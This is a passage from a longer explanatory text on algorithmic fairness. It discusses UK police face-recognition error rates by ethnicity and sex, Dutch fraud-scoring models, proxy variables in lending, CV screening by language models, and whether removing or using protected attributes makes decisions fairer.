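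The most detailed recent results come from Britain. Police there compare photographs of unknown suspects, often from CCTV, with about 19 million pictures taken in custody. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests. The software, made by Cognitec, gives each possible match a similarity score, and users can set a minimum score for the matches it returns.

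For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), scientists compared photographs of 401 volunteers with a database of about 180,000 custody images. With no match threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Differences between groups appeared once the scientists set a threshold.

| Volunteers | Software returns a wrong person (threshold 0.8) | Software finds the right person (threshold 0.9) |
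|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |

The first column covers searches for people who were not in the database, so any result was wrong. A false match harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, not the person in the CCTV picture. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, describe how police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, over a burglary in a city he had never visited, after the national software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. They held him for almost ten hours. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented wrongful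 arrests linked to face recognition by March 2026.

A general shortage of dark-skinned faces in the training data, which people often assume causes such gaps, would not by itself explain the British figures. The software returned a wrong person for 9.9% of the searches for Black women and only 0.4% of those for Black men. A shortage of Black women in particular might explain this difference, but the laboratory tested the finished product and did not examine how Cognitec had trained it. The make-up of the test database cannot explain the differences, because its custody images contained equal numbers of each ethnic group and sex. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, lists training data as only one possible source of discrimination, along with the design of the technology and the choice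 of people on a watchlist.

The threshold also makes a large difference. At 0.7, the software returned a wrong person in 71.6% of searches for Black women and 8.4% of those for white men. At 0.85, the overall rate was 0.2%, the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and the software still found 97.4% of the people who were in the database. So a stricter setting could have removed most of the harm without new training data. But Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

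The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that, within a range of thresholds, it made no mistakes on the same photographs for any group. Outside that range, some differences between groups returned. At a very strict threshold, for example, it found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of white and 92.5% of Black volunteers. Perfect scores on clear photographs of volunteers do not guarantee the same accuracy on blurred CCTV stills. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that officers were uploading unsuitable pictures, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

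### Data that are out of date

A sample can represent its own time well and still mislead about the present. The lender's target is repayment within three years, so its newest complete records describe loans made at least three years ago. If employers have since moved many staff to short contracts, a short time in the job no longer signals the risk it used to. Collecting more records from the earlier period would only measure the old relationship between time in the job and repayment more precisely. If employers changed the contracts of group B first, the old weight on time in the job harms that group most.

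The lender could throw away its older records, but this makes the shortage of data worse. If it keeps only the newest fifth, the number of comparable borrowers in group B falls from 100 to 20, and the standard error of their estimated repayment rate rises from 4.5 to 10 percentage points. For group A, which has more records, the standard error rises less, from 1 point to 2.3.

Fairness research has itself relied heavily on old data. Its most familiar dataset is Adult, the source of the income task that Chen and colleagues used. Adult contains 48,842 records from the United States in 1994, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021). Its $50,000 income threshold is equivalent to more than $100,000 today. German Credit, also popular, has 1,000 records from 1973 to 1975. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025)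 complained that studies still commonly relied on a few such datasets despite known faults, including artificial tasks and serious coding mistakes.

In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Frances Ding and colleagues offered a replacement for the Adult dataset, with new prediction tasks built from a much larger census survey that covers every American state and several years. They found that Adult's $50,000 income threshold was an awkward choice, because few women in the 1994 data earned that much, and that moving the threshold changed how unfair a model appeared. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in another, its accuracy and fairness changed unpredictably, so a lender cannot assume that a model that passed a fairness test in one state will pass in another. Simson and colleagues compared seven fairness methods on 44 datasets, nearly 60% of them American, and found that no method was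 consistently the best.

Changes in the world have also made models in daily use less reliable. The University of Michigan's hospital used a commercial model from Epic Systems to warn staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the hospital switched it off because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was raising false alarms. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, who described the case in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, suspected that the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed.

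Staff noticed that failure because it produced so many alarms. A gradual change that affects one small group is much easier to miss. If the lender's error rate for group B doubled from 20% to 40%, its overall error rate would rise by only one percentage point, because group B makes up 5% of the records.

### The case against collecting more

Collecting data can intrude on the people it is supposed to help. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that contractors gathering faces for Google's Pixel 4 phone had targeted homeless people with dark skin in Atlanta, and that managers had told them to hide that they were recording. Google wanted the phone to work for people with darker skin, which is what supporters of better data ask for. The British scientists obtained informed consent from their 401 volunteers, but they filled the rest of the database with police custody photographs.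 The inspectors who reported in November 2026 found that police had kept custody images they should have deleted.

Making a system more accurate for a group that the data left out may not benefit that group. StopWatch, which campaigns for fair and accountable policing, argues that accuracy is just one problem among many with police face recognition. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that the force paused its live cameras after a study found they were significantly more likely to identify Black people than other people. Patients benefit when a diagnostic program recognises their disease more often, but people whom the police scan in the street may not want to be recognised more often. This objection applies to certain uses of the technology and is not an argument against better data for a hospital or a lender.

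The more general objection is that extra records help only if their labels are right. Chen and colleagues left prejudiced labels outside the scope of their work, and warned that collecting more data can set off feedback loops. In the earlier college example, the selectors turned down 100 qualified applicants, all from one district. If the records had included only three of them, a model would have had little evidence linking the district to rejection, and would probably have scored later applicants from there on their grades. With all 100, it can learn the selectors' rule exactly. Blum and Stangl's result on heavily mislabelled groups supports this objection, since it holds even with unlimited data.

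Daneshjou and colleagues found that dermatologists, who often label skin images, were also less accurate on dark skin. Having the same doctors label thousands more photographs would have added their mistakes to the training data. To avoid this, the researchers used laboratory diagnoses, which cost more and exist only for patients who have had a biopsy.

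## The view that inputs standing in for race or sex should be removed

The college in the earlier example rejected 100 qualified people because of where they lived, and its model could copy that rule only because the designers had included district as a feature. Suppose they remove district, and qualified applicants from the two groups otherwise look alike. The selectors admitted 900 of the 1,000 qualified applicants, and the remaining features don't distinguish the 100 they rejected, so the model gives all 1,000 a score of about 0.9. It no longer gives qualified applicants from one district lower scores, although nobody has corrected a label, collected a new record or even found out that the selectors were prejudiced.

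People who favour this approach want designers to leave out protected attributes, a practice researchers call blindness or fairness through unawareness. Most also want designers to leave out proxies, because removing race from the inputs does little if a model can infer it from other features.

### The legal and moral case

A ban on deciding by race would achieve little if a lender could decide by something that stands in for race. In the practice known as redlining, American lenders used maps to refuse mortgages in neighbourhoods where many Black people lived, without needing to ask any applicant's race. A model that uses postcode can reproduce this policy without anybody intending it. The legal idea of direct discrimination therefore covers stand-ins as well as the attribute itself. Covering stand-ins now matters more in American lending, because the federal credit regulation no longer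 contains an effects test but still forbids lenders to decide by race.

The moral argument is broader than the law. Courts that use COMPAS ask defendants whether their father or mother was ever arrested, which defendants cannot control. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, connect the objection to using such information with luck egalitarianism, the view that people should answer for their voluntary choices but not for circumstances they did not choose. The objection holds even if the question improves predictions and the tool treats every racial group alike.

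Controlling the inputs also has a practical advantage, because anyone can read a list of inputs before a system starts making decisions about people. The group measures require recorded outcomes and everyone's group membership, which a tester usually gets only afterwards. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that officials in Rotterdam could have spotted the biases of a welfare-fraud model by comparing its inputs with the kinds of people the Dutch welfare system had historically distrusted.

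### Which inputs people consider fair

If some inputs are unfair in themselves, somebody has to decide which ones. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 576 Americans whether it was fair to base bail decisions on each of ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects. These are the answers of 196 of them, recruited from an online work platform. The remaining answers were neutral.

| Information about the defendant | Fair | Unfair |
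|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

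The other 380 people, whom a survey firm had chosen to resemble the population, ranked the inputs in a similar order but agreed with each other less.

The researchers also asked people to rate each input on eight properties, including whether it was relevant, reliable, private, a matter of choice or a cause of the outcome. A simple formula predicted from these ratings whether a person would call the input fair, and was right about 87% of the time. People therefore seem to reason in similar ways and disagree mainly about the facts, particularly what causes crime. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues hope that data could settle some of these disagreements. That seems optimistic for a question like whether a bad neighbourhood makes someone reoffend, which criminologists have debated for decades.

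These results support removing proxies less than they seem to. Two of the eight properties concerned discrimination: whether an input harms protected groups, and whether belonging to such a group causes the input. Neither was a statistically significant predictor of people's judgements. Most respondents who objected to school grades probably did so because they thought grades had nothing to do with bail, not because they saw grades as a stand-in for race.

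None of the ten inputs was race or sex. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) asked 234 American graduates about both. Of these, 91.5% wanted a tool for predicting reoffending to use criminal history, 35.5% age, 17.5% sex and 6.0% race. Those who accepted age often argued that younger people are less mature and have more years ahead in which to offend. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review that covers six studies of this kind, also found that people preferred inputs directly related to the decision and considered race and political affiliation less fair than age and health.

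A developer could use such answers to score a whole model by the share of people who accept every input it uses. On the figures in the table, a tool that used only current charges and the defendant's own record would score at least 89%. Adding school grades would cut the score to 21% at most. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes three versions of the question researchers can ask: whether an input is fair outright, whether it is fair if it makes the predictions more accurate, and whether it is fair even if it widens the gap between groups. It also warns that the people who judge the inputs may have prejudices of their own.

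People disagree more about lending. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) gave 18 people without AI training a model built on the German Credit data. Nine said that designers should leave some features out altogether. Their lists included sex and foreign-worker status, but also whether the applicant had a telephone, which no law protects. Eight would allow such features if the model gave them little or no weight. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study, *I think this is fair*, and asked people which features the decisions should not discriminate by. The 26 people whose answers they analysed picked 19 of the 20 features at least once, yet only three wanted to exclude any from training. Both samples are small, and the difference in results suggests that support for removing inputs depends heavily on how researchers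 ask the question.

### Why blindness fails on its own

Neither the American health-care tool nor the admissions program at St George's had race as an input, yet both disadvantaged people who were not white. The admissions program used two strong proxies, surname and place of birth, which someone reading the list of inputs carefully could have removed. Features that each reveal little about a person's race or sex, but reveal a lot when combined, are harder to deal with.

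Suppose 20% of a lender's applicants belong to group B and the rest belong to group A. Renting a home, working shifts and using a prepaid phone are each three times as common in group B as in group A. Before the lender knows any of these features, the odds that an applicant belongs to group B are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If the features are unrelated to each other within each group, each one the applicant has multiplies those odds by three.

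| What the lender knows | Odds of group B | Chance of group B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 20% |
| The applicant rents | 0.75 | 43% |
| ...and works shifts | 2.25 | 69% |
| ...and has a prepaid phone | 6.75 | 87% |

Real features overlap. For example, people who work shifts may be more likely to rent, whatever their group. Each feature therefore adds less than this, but a real lender may have hundreds of them.

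Most proxies indicate race or sex only imperfectly, but Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, found a perfect one in the German Credit data, where every unmarried applicant who borrowed to buy a car was a man. If a model approves someone for a set of reasons that includes those two facts, the reasons can apply only to men, even though the model never uses sex. Sonna and Grastien proved that whenever the data contain such a proxy, a rule that uses sex and a rule that does not can give every real applicant the same decision. Checking whether sex appears in the formula therefore cannot settle whether the decisions depend on it. The car-loan pattern is probably an accident of having only 1,000 old records, and a larger set would surely include an unmarried woman who borrowed to buy a car.

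Developers can measure that degree by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other features. They usually score the classifier by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of the group it is predicting than to a randomly chosen person outside it. Suppose a classifier that predicts membership in group B gives two members of group B scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three members of group A scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The member of group B has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

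A high AUC for predicting group membership from all the features together is a warning that the model can still infer it, but does not show which features to remove. Even if the lender drops the prepaid phone, it can still be 69% sure that a shift worker who rents belongs to group B. The lender could drop every feature correlated with group membership, but it may then have little left to predict with.

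### Two Dutch fraud scores

Two Dutch systems for detecting benefit fraud show how this works with real inputs. From 2017, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. Investigators visited some of them at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes to see how many people lived there.

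Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code, and the city accidentally released some of the training data. The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood, past relationships, mental health and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. About 20 of the inputs concerned language. To measure their effect, the journalists made two copies of the data, one in which everyone had poor Dutch and one in which everyone had good Dutch, and left the rest of each record unchanged. The model was 2.22 times as likely to put people in the high-risk group when their Dutch was poor. In a similar experiment with sex, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in that group.

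Because the journalists changed only the inputs in question, other differences between people cannot explain these gaps. But the method does not show whether the model was wrong. Rotterdam refused to release the labels, so Lighthouse Reports could not check whether people with poor Dutch had broken the rules more often. This hardly matters to those who object to the inputs themselves. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people for checks by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also read poorly, but it eventually agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

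Rotterdam tried removing inputs, changing its selection four times before it suspended the model in 2021. Van Schie and colleagues list some of the inputs with their importance to the model, on a scale where the most important input scores 100.

| Input | Importance | Removed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100 | No |
| Days since the city set a language requirement | 15.2 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.4 | No |
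| Age at first childbirth | 11.2 | No |
| Number of children | 10.9 | No |
| Sex | 9.9 | Yes |
| Has met the language requirement | 4.2 | Yes |
| Spoken Dutch | 3.8 | Yes |

The city removed sex but kept age at first childbirth, which it calculated by subtracting the oldest child's age from the mother's. If that field was blank for men, any number in it identified a woman. Caseworkers' judgements were also inputs, and they probably carried information about language. Lighthouse Reports found that caseworkers often judged people who had not passed the language requirement unlikely to find work quickly.

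Van Schie and colleagues make the more basic criticism that almost none of the 315 inputs had a direct causal link to fraud. None recorded how much money people received or whether they met the conditions for it, and some recorded good reasons for not working, such as illness. Much of the list would be irrelevant by the standards of the people who judged COMPAS, whether or not the inputs stood in for race.

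The student-grant checks are a harder case because they used only three inputs, all of which sound reasonable. DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, paid a larger grant to students who lived away from their parents, and it looked for students who claimed this grant while living at home. To find them, it gave higher scores to students who took vocational courses, were younger or lived close to their parents. Inspectors were more likely to visit students with high scores.

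Van Schie and colleagues cite a group of lawyers who reported in 2023 that 97% of their 397 clients accused of this fraud had a migration background. People who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of the students DUO checked, so the figure exaggerates how precisely the checks singled out one group. But the three inputs work as proxies, because students with a migration background are more likely to take vocational courses and to live near their parents. In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination, and the government later set aside €61 million for the students affected.

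Removing proxies would not have been a simple remedy here. DUO could easily have dropped type of course, which has no obvious connection with lying about an address. Distance is relevant, because students registered two streets from their parents' home have less reason to have moved out and can more easily pretend that they have. A score based only on distance would have been more defensible, but DUO would still have sent inspectors more often to students with a migration background. DUO could have avoided this by choosing students at random, but if the score had any predictive value, that would have meant checking more honest students.

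### A test for proxies

A lender with hundreds of features needs a consistent rule for deciding which are proxies for race or sex. Many American lenders sort their features into green, yellow and red lists, partly by judgement, and regulators have given them no numerical standard. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposed one. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods, so it has a commercial interest in showing that lenders can keep useful features.

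The test takes one feature and one group at a time. The lender divides the feature's values into regions, for instance ten equal slices of applicants from the lowest income to the highest, and calculates the group's share of the applicants in each region. If the highest of these shares reaches a threshold T, the feature counts as a proxy. The threshold is

T = Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence that the lender requires. B means how many times as common the values in that region must be among group members as among everyone else. It plays the same role as the number three in the example of renters and shift workers.

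Suppose the lender sets B at 19. For a group that makes up half of all applicants, T is 9.5/(0.5 + 9.5), or 95%. For a group that makes up 3%, it is 0.57/(0.97 + 0.57), or 37%. A region where 40% of applicants belong to the smaller group is as revealing as one where 95% belong to the larger group. If the lender applied the 95% threshold to both groups, it would catch a proxy for the smaller group only when the proxy's values were at least 614 times as common among members as among other applicants.

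Sharma tests the most revealing region because averages can hide it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants belong to a particular club, and 92 of those 100 come from group B, which makes up 20% of all applicants. With the parameter B set to 19, the threshold is 83%, so club membership counts as a proxy. Its AUC is 0.52, barely better than guessing, because the other 9,900 applicants all have the same value for it. A flexible model could still treat the 100 members differently. In Sharma's experiments with artificial data, a feature that concentrated a group in one narrow range also had an AUC of 0.52, though the group's share peaked at 91%.

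The choice of B largely determines the result. Sharma found that education in Californian census data was a proxy for the census category "some other race", which made up 11.7% of the records. The group's share among people without a high-school diploma was at least 29%, just above the 28% threshold for B = 3. With B = 19, the threshold would have been 72%, and education would have been well below it and not counted as a proxy. Sharma suggests that lenders take guidance on B from features the industry already accepts, such as credit scores, which differ between racial groups. A lender that follows this advice will tend to find its existing practice acceptable.

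The test also misses features that act together. Renting, shift work and the prepaid phone each have a B of 3, so all three pass if the lender's threshold is 19, but an applicant with all three is 87% likely to be in group B. Sharma acknowledges this gap and recommends checking the model's outcomes for disparate impact as well. Lenders rarely know applicants' race and usually estimate it from surname and address. They can lower the threshold to allow for errors in the estimate, but they cannot properly test postcode because the estimate already uses it.

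### Adjusting a feature instead of dropping it

Dropping a proxy usually makes predictions less accurate, and it can make decisions less fair. Sharma therefore proposes altering the proxy until it passes the test. The length of someone's credit history, for example, helps predict repayment but also reveals age, because only older people can have a very long one. A lender could cap it at, say, 15 years. Everyone with a longer history would be recorded as having 15 years, and the lower values would still help predict repayment.

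Sharma's method automates this by adding a correction to each applicant's value. A second program calculates the correction from the applicant's other features. Training adjusts this program so that its corrections lower the group's highest share in any region while changing the values as little as possible. The lender needs data on group membership to train the program, but not to use it on new applicants.

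In the artificial data, every proxy passed the test after adjustment. When the original feature was a strong predictor, the adjusted one kept between 68% and 90% of the accuracy that dropping it would have lost. In the Californian data, dropping education lowered the AUC for predicting income from 0.896 to 0.887. One adjusted version of education cut the highest group share from 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of the accuracy that dropping it would have lost. Because that loss was small, a lender in this position could have dropped education altogether and still predicted income almost as well.

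A more serious weakness is that the second program calculates its correction from features that the lender's model also uses. A flexible enough model could in principle learn the correction and undo it. The adjusted feature reveals less about group membership by itself, but the full set of features reveals as much as before. The correction may satisfy a lawyer who checks inputs one at a time, but it offers less to someone who believes that group membership should not affect the decision at all.

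### Language models that read whole CVs

A feature can be removed only if somebody chose the features. Employers now also use language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, which can read a whole CV and recommend whom to interview without being given a list of inputs. The applicant's name, clubs, college and writing style can all act as proxies for race or sex. Sharma cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on their dialect alone. Kondapally and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of bias increases when a model compares texts in different dialects side by side, which is how a recruiter would often use it.

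Experiments with CVs have found bias both against women and in their favour. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested models that rank CVs by how closely they match a job description, changing only the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the tests and names associated with women in only 11.1%. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five chatbot models score about 361,000 invented CVs. These models gave higher scores to women than to equally qualified men, but lower scores to Black men. The differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

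David Rozado (2025) gave 22 language models pairs of CVs for 70 occupations and swapped the male and female names between them. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. They chose whichever candidate came first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, so the order of the CVs mattered more than the sex of the applicant. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) added realistic details to the task, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the results should not be taken to describe current ones. But they show that an employer cannot assume which group a model will favour. The case for removing names is the same whichever group the model favours, because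 a white man rejected for his name has the same complaint as a Black man rejected for his.

Removing names works when nothing else reveals an applicant's race or sex. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and gave each label to men and women equally often, the models chose men and women equally often. But his CVs contained little else that could reveal sex. Karvonen and Marks found that models could infer race from an applicant's college and become biased without the name. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this, so a recruiter reading it would not have noticed.

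Karvonen and Marks had more success by identifying the patterns of activity inside the models that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralising them while the models read the CVs. This cut the differences in interview rates to less than 2.5% in every test and usually to less than 1%. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model does not have. Sharma suggests screening the text first and rewriting passages that reveal group membership, for example by turning dialect into standard English. Researchers have done little to check whether such rewriting preserves what the applicant meant.

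An employer could instead use one program to extract a few agreed facts from each CV, such as qualifications and years of relevant work, and give only those to the model that ranks applicants. People could then once again read the list of inputs and argue about it. Employers would have to leave the name of the college off the list, which many would be reluctant to do.

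## The view that removing inputs makes decisions less fair

An employer that reduces each CV to a few agreed facts removes many signs of race and sex but also discards information that could help some applicants. Many economists and computer scientists think this practice often hurts the groups the employer wants to protect. They would keep as many useful features as possible and let the model, or at least its builders, use race or sex.

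### The same fact can mean different things

Suppose an employer has accurate records of how 1,000 men and 1,000 women performed after it hired them. Among those with no gap in their employment history, 70% of the men and 70% of the women performed well. Of the 200 men with a gap, many of whom had lost earlier jobs through poor work, only 40% performed well. Of the 400 women with a gap, most of whom had been raising children, 70% performed well. Four models with different inputs would predict the following chances of good performance.

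| Inputs | Man, no gap | Man with gap | Woman, no gap | Woman with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap and sex | 70% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Gap only | 70% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Sex only | 64% | 64% | 70% | 70% |
| Neither | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

If the employer accepts everyone at 65% or above, the model that uses only the gap rejects 400 women who are as good as anyone it accepts. Its impact ratio is 0.75. Of the people who would perform well, it accepts 60% of the women and 87.5% of the men. Adding sex as an input corrects this error.

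Supporters of removal can reply that removing the gap as well also gets these women accepted, but it also accepts 200 more men, 120 of whom will perform badly. The model that uses only sex is a problem for opponents of removal, because it rejects every man, including 800 with a 70% chance of doing well. Knowing someone's sex helps here only when the model also has the feature whose meaning differs between men and women.

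*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one of the inputs reflects prejudice. A firm predicts people's future sales from their past sales and their managers' ratings. The ratings are informative for men, but the managers give every woman the lowest mark. A model that isn't given gender has to treat a low rating as a sign of lower future sales for anyone, while a model that is given gender can learn to ignore the ratings of women.

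This works because the target, sales, is accurate. If the firm predicted the managers' ratings instead, a model given each person's sex would learn to score women lower. The case for using a protected attribute is therefore strong when the features are biased but weak when the labels are.

### Thin files and larger feature sets

A shortage of features can hurt a group even when every feature means the same for everyone. Suppose a lender scores applicants' reliability from 0 to 100, and the average is 60 in both groups. Scores contain errors, so the best prediction lies between an applicant's own score and the average:

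prediction = average + r × (score − average)

Here r is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Suppose r is 0.8 for applicants with long credit histories and 0.3 for those with short ones, who mostly belong to group B. If two applicants both score 90, the one with the long history gets a prediction of 84 and the one with the short history gets 69. A lender that requires 75 cannot approve anyone with a short history, because even a perfect score gives a prediction of only 72.

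A short credit history does not always harm an applicant. If the lender required a prediction of only 50, it would approve someone with a short history who scored 30 and refuse someone with a long history and the same score. Short histories harm the best applicants when standards are strict. Adding rent payments might raise r for short histories to 0.7, which would give the applicant who scored 90 a prediction of 81.

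Some evidence for this comes from outside machine learning. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues cite studies of "ban the box" rules, which stop employers from asking about criminal records. The rules seem to have made employers less willing to hire Black applicants, perhaps because employers used race to predict who had a record. But human recruiters can usually guess an applicant's race, so the studies do not show what a model without access to race would do.

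Zhang and Harman (2021), in *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness*, tested how the size of the feature set and the amount of training data affect a model's fairness. Extending the feature set improved fairness by 38% on average, while adding more records did not improve it. This fits Chen and colleagues' argument that extra records cannot make up for missing features. Because the 38% is an average, some added features may have reduced fairness, and a developer cannot tell from it which features to add.

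### College admissions

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan made the general argument for race-aware prediction in *Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2018 paper separate from the 2025 work of the same name. Suppose a college wants students who will get good grades and also wants more Black students. However many Black and white students it decides to admit, it will want those in each group who are likely to get the best grades, and the most accurate predictor is the best way to find them. The college's wish for diversity should therefore change how many students it admits from each group, but not how it ranks students within each group.

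They tested this on a nationally representative sample of American teenagers, predicting college performance with and without race and then simulating admissions. At the same average grades, the college could admit a substantially larger share of minority students using the race-aware predictions. One reason may be that the same test score means different things for different students. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues compare two applicants who scored 1,100 on the SAT, one from a rich suburb of Chicago and one from a poor and violent part of the city. The second has probably overcome much more to earn that score. This is a better argument for adding information about neighbourhoods and schools than for adding race.

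The result also depends on the college using a separate cutoff for each group. With one cutoff for everyone, adding race as an input could reduce admissions from a group whose members tend to get lower college grades than their school records predict. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-based affirmative action in admissions, so American colleges can hardly use separate cutoffs.

Removing race may also make rankings less stable. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) retrained admissions models on random resamples of the same data to measure how much each applicant's rank depended on chance. Under any given policy, at most 9% of applicants were consistently ranked in the top 20%. Removing race made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants. This harm differs from bias because an arbitrary ranking need not favour any group.

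### Open and hidden use of a protected attribute

Some developers try to satisfy both sides. They use the protected attribute during training to equalise selection rates, then leave it out of the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that this is worse than using the attribute openly. If a model is trained to select more women but gender is not one of its inputs, it will give people higher scores for whatever traits are more common among women.

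They demonstrated this with 2,000 invented job applicants. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, and women averaged 5 years while men averaged 11. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring. A standard method of this kind made hiring rates for women and men nearly equal by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men with much less experience.

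Employers are unlikely to record hair length, so the researchers repeated the test on about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at almost the same rate. To imitate prejudice, they changed the labels of a quarter of the admitted women to "rejected". The other features predicted sex only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59. The method still changed 43 students from admitted to rejected, and five of them were women whose applications resembled men's. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a model may favour subfields that attract more women, such as human-computer interaction, over machine learning, and so penalise women who enter fields dominated by men.

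The open alternative gives each group its own threshold. To narrow a gap with the fewest extra errors, a college should admit the women who just missed the cutoff and reject the men who just passed it. Lipton and colleagues proved that no blind rule with the same selection rates can be more accurate than this one. In the admissions data, the original impact ratio was 0.714. The hidden method could raise it only to 0.776, and separate thresholds reached a trivially higher 0.783 with the same accuracy. But separate thresholds could also bring the ratio to about 1 while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point.

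Thresholds also keep the order within each group, so a better-qualified woman never loses her place to a less qualified woman. However, the proof covers only selection rates and does not establish that equal rates are the right goal. Rejected men could complain that less qualified women were selected.

### What automatic feature selection discards

Developers often let a program choose the features, to save computing time or to stop the model from fitting quirks in the data. Most of these programs select the features most strongly linked to the label across all records, so a small group has little influence on the choice.

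Suppose 95% of a lender's records come from group A and 5% from group B. Whether a seasonal worker's employer rehires them each year explains 40% of the variation in repayment in group B, but none in group A, where few people do seasonal work. Over all the records, it explains about 2%. The number of credit cards a person has explains 3% in both groups. If the program has room for only one more feature, it keeps the number of credit cards and discards rehiring, the best available predictor of repayment in group B.

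Three selectors in scikit-learn, a popular programming library, work as follows:

- SelectKBest keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring features.
- SelectPercentile keeps a fixed percentage of them, 10% by default.
- SelectFpr keeps every feature whose link to the label is unlikely to be due to chance.

With 48,000 records, SelectFpr would keep both of the lender's features. With only 100 records, it would probably drop both.

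Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, took 37 sequences of data preparation and training, most of them from the data-science website Kaggle, and ran each one with and without a given step to see whose predictions changed. They then applied common steps, including the three selectors, to several kinds of model on four datasets. SelectKBest and SelectPercentile often increased unfairness, while SelectFpr caused little or none. They attribute the difference to SelectFpr removing fewer features.

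Their measure counts a step as biased if its changes favour either group, even when those changes offset an existing imbalance. In one model built on the German Credit data, SelectKBest changed the prediction from good credit to bad for 3.6% of men and 1.1% of women, which counted as bias in favour of women. But adding SelectKBest and one other step almost eliminated an 11.7-percentage-point gap in approval rates that had favoured men. Following the general advice and removing SelectKBest would have made this model less fair.

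### Testing the advice on neighbouring datasets

In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked whether such advice still holds when the assumed causal relationships in a dataset change slightly. Their program first infers a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The direction of some arrows often can't be determined from the data, so several graphs fit equally well. For each graph, the program estimates the strength of each link and generates artificial datasets, discarding artificial people who differ too much from the real ones. It then trains models with and without a particular practice and searches for two similar datasets where the practice improves equal opportunity on one and worsens it on the other.

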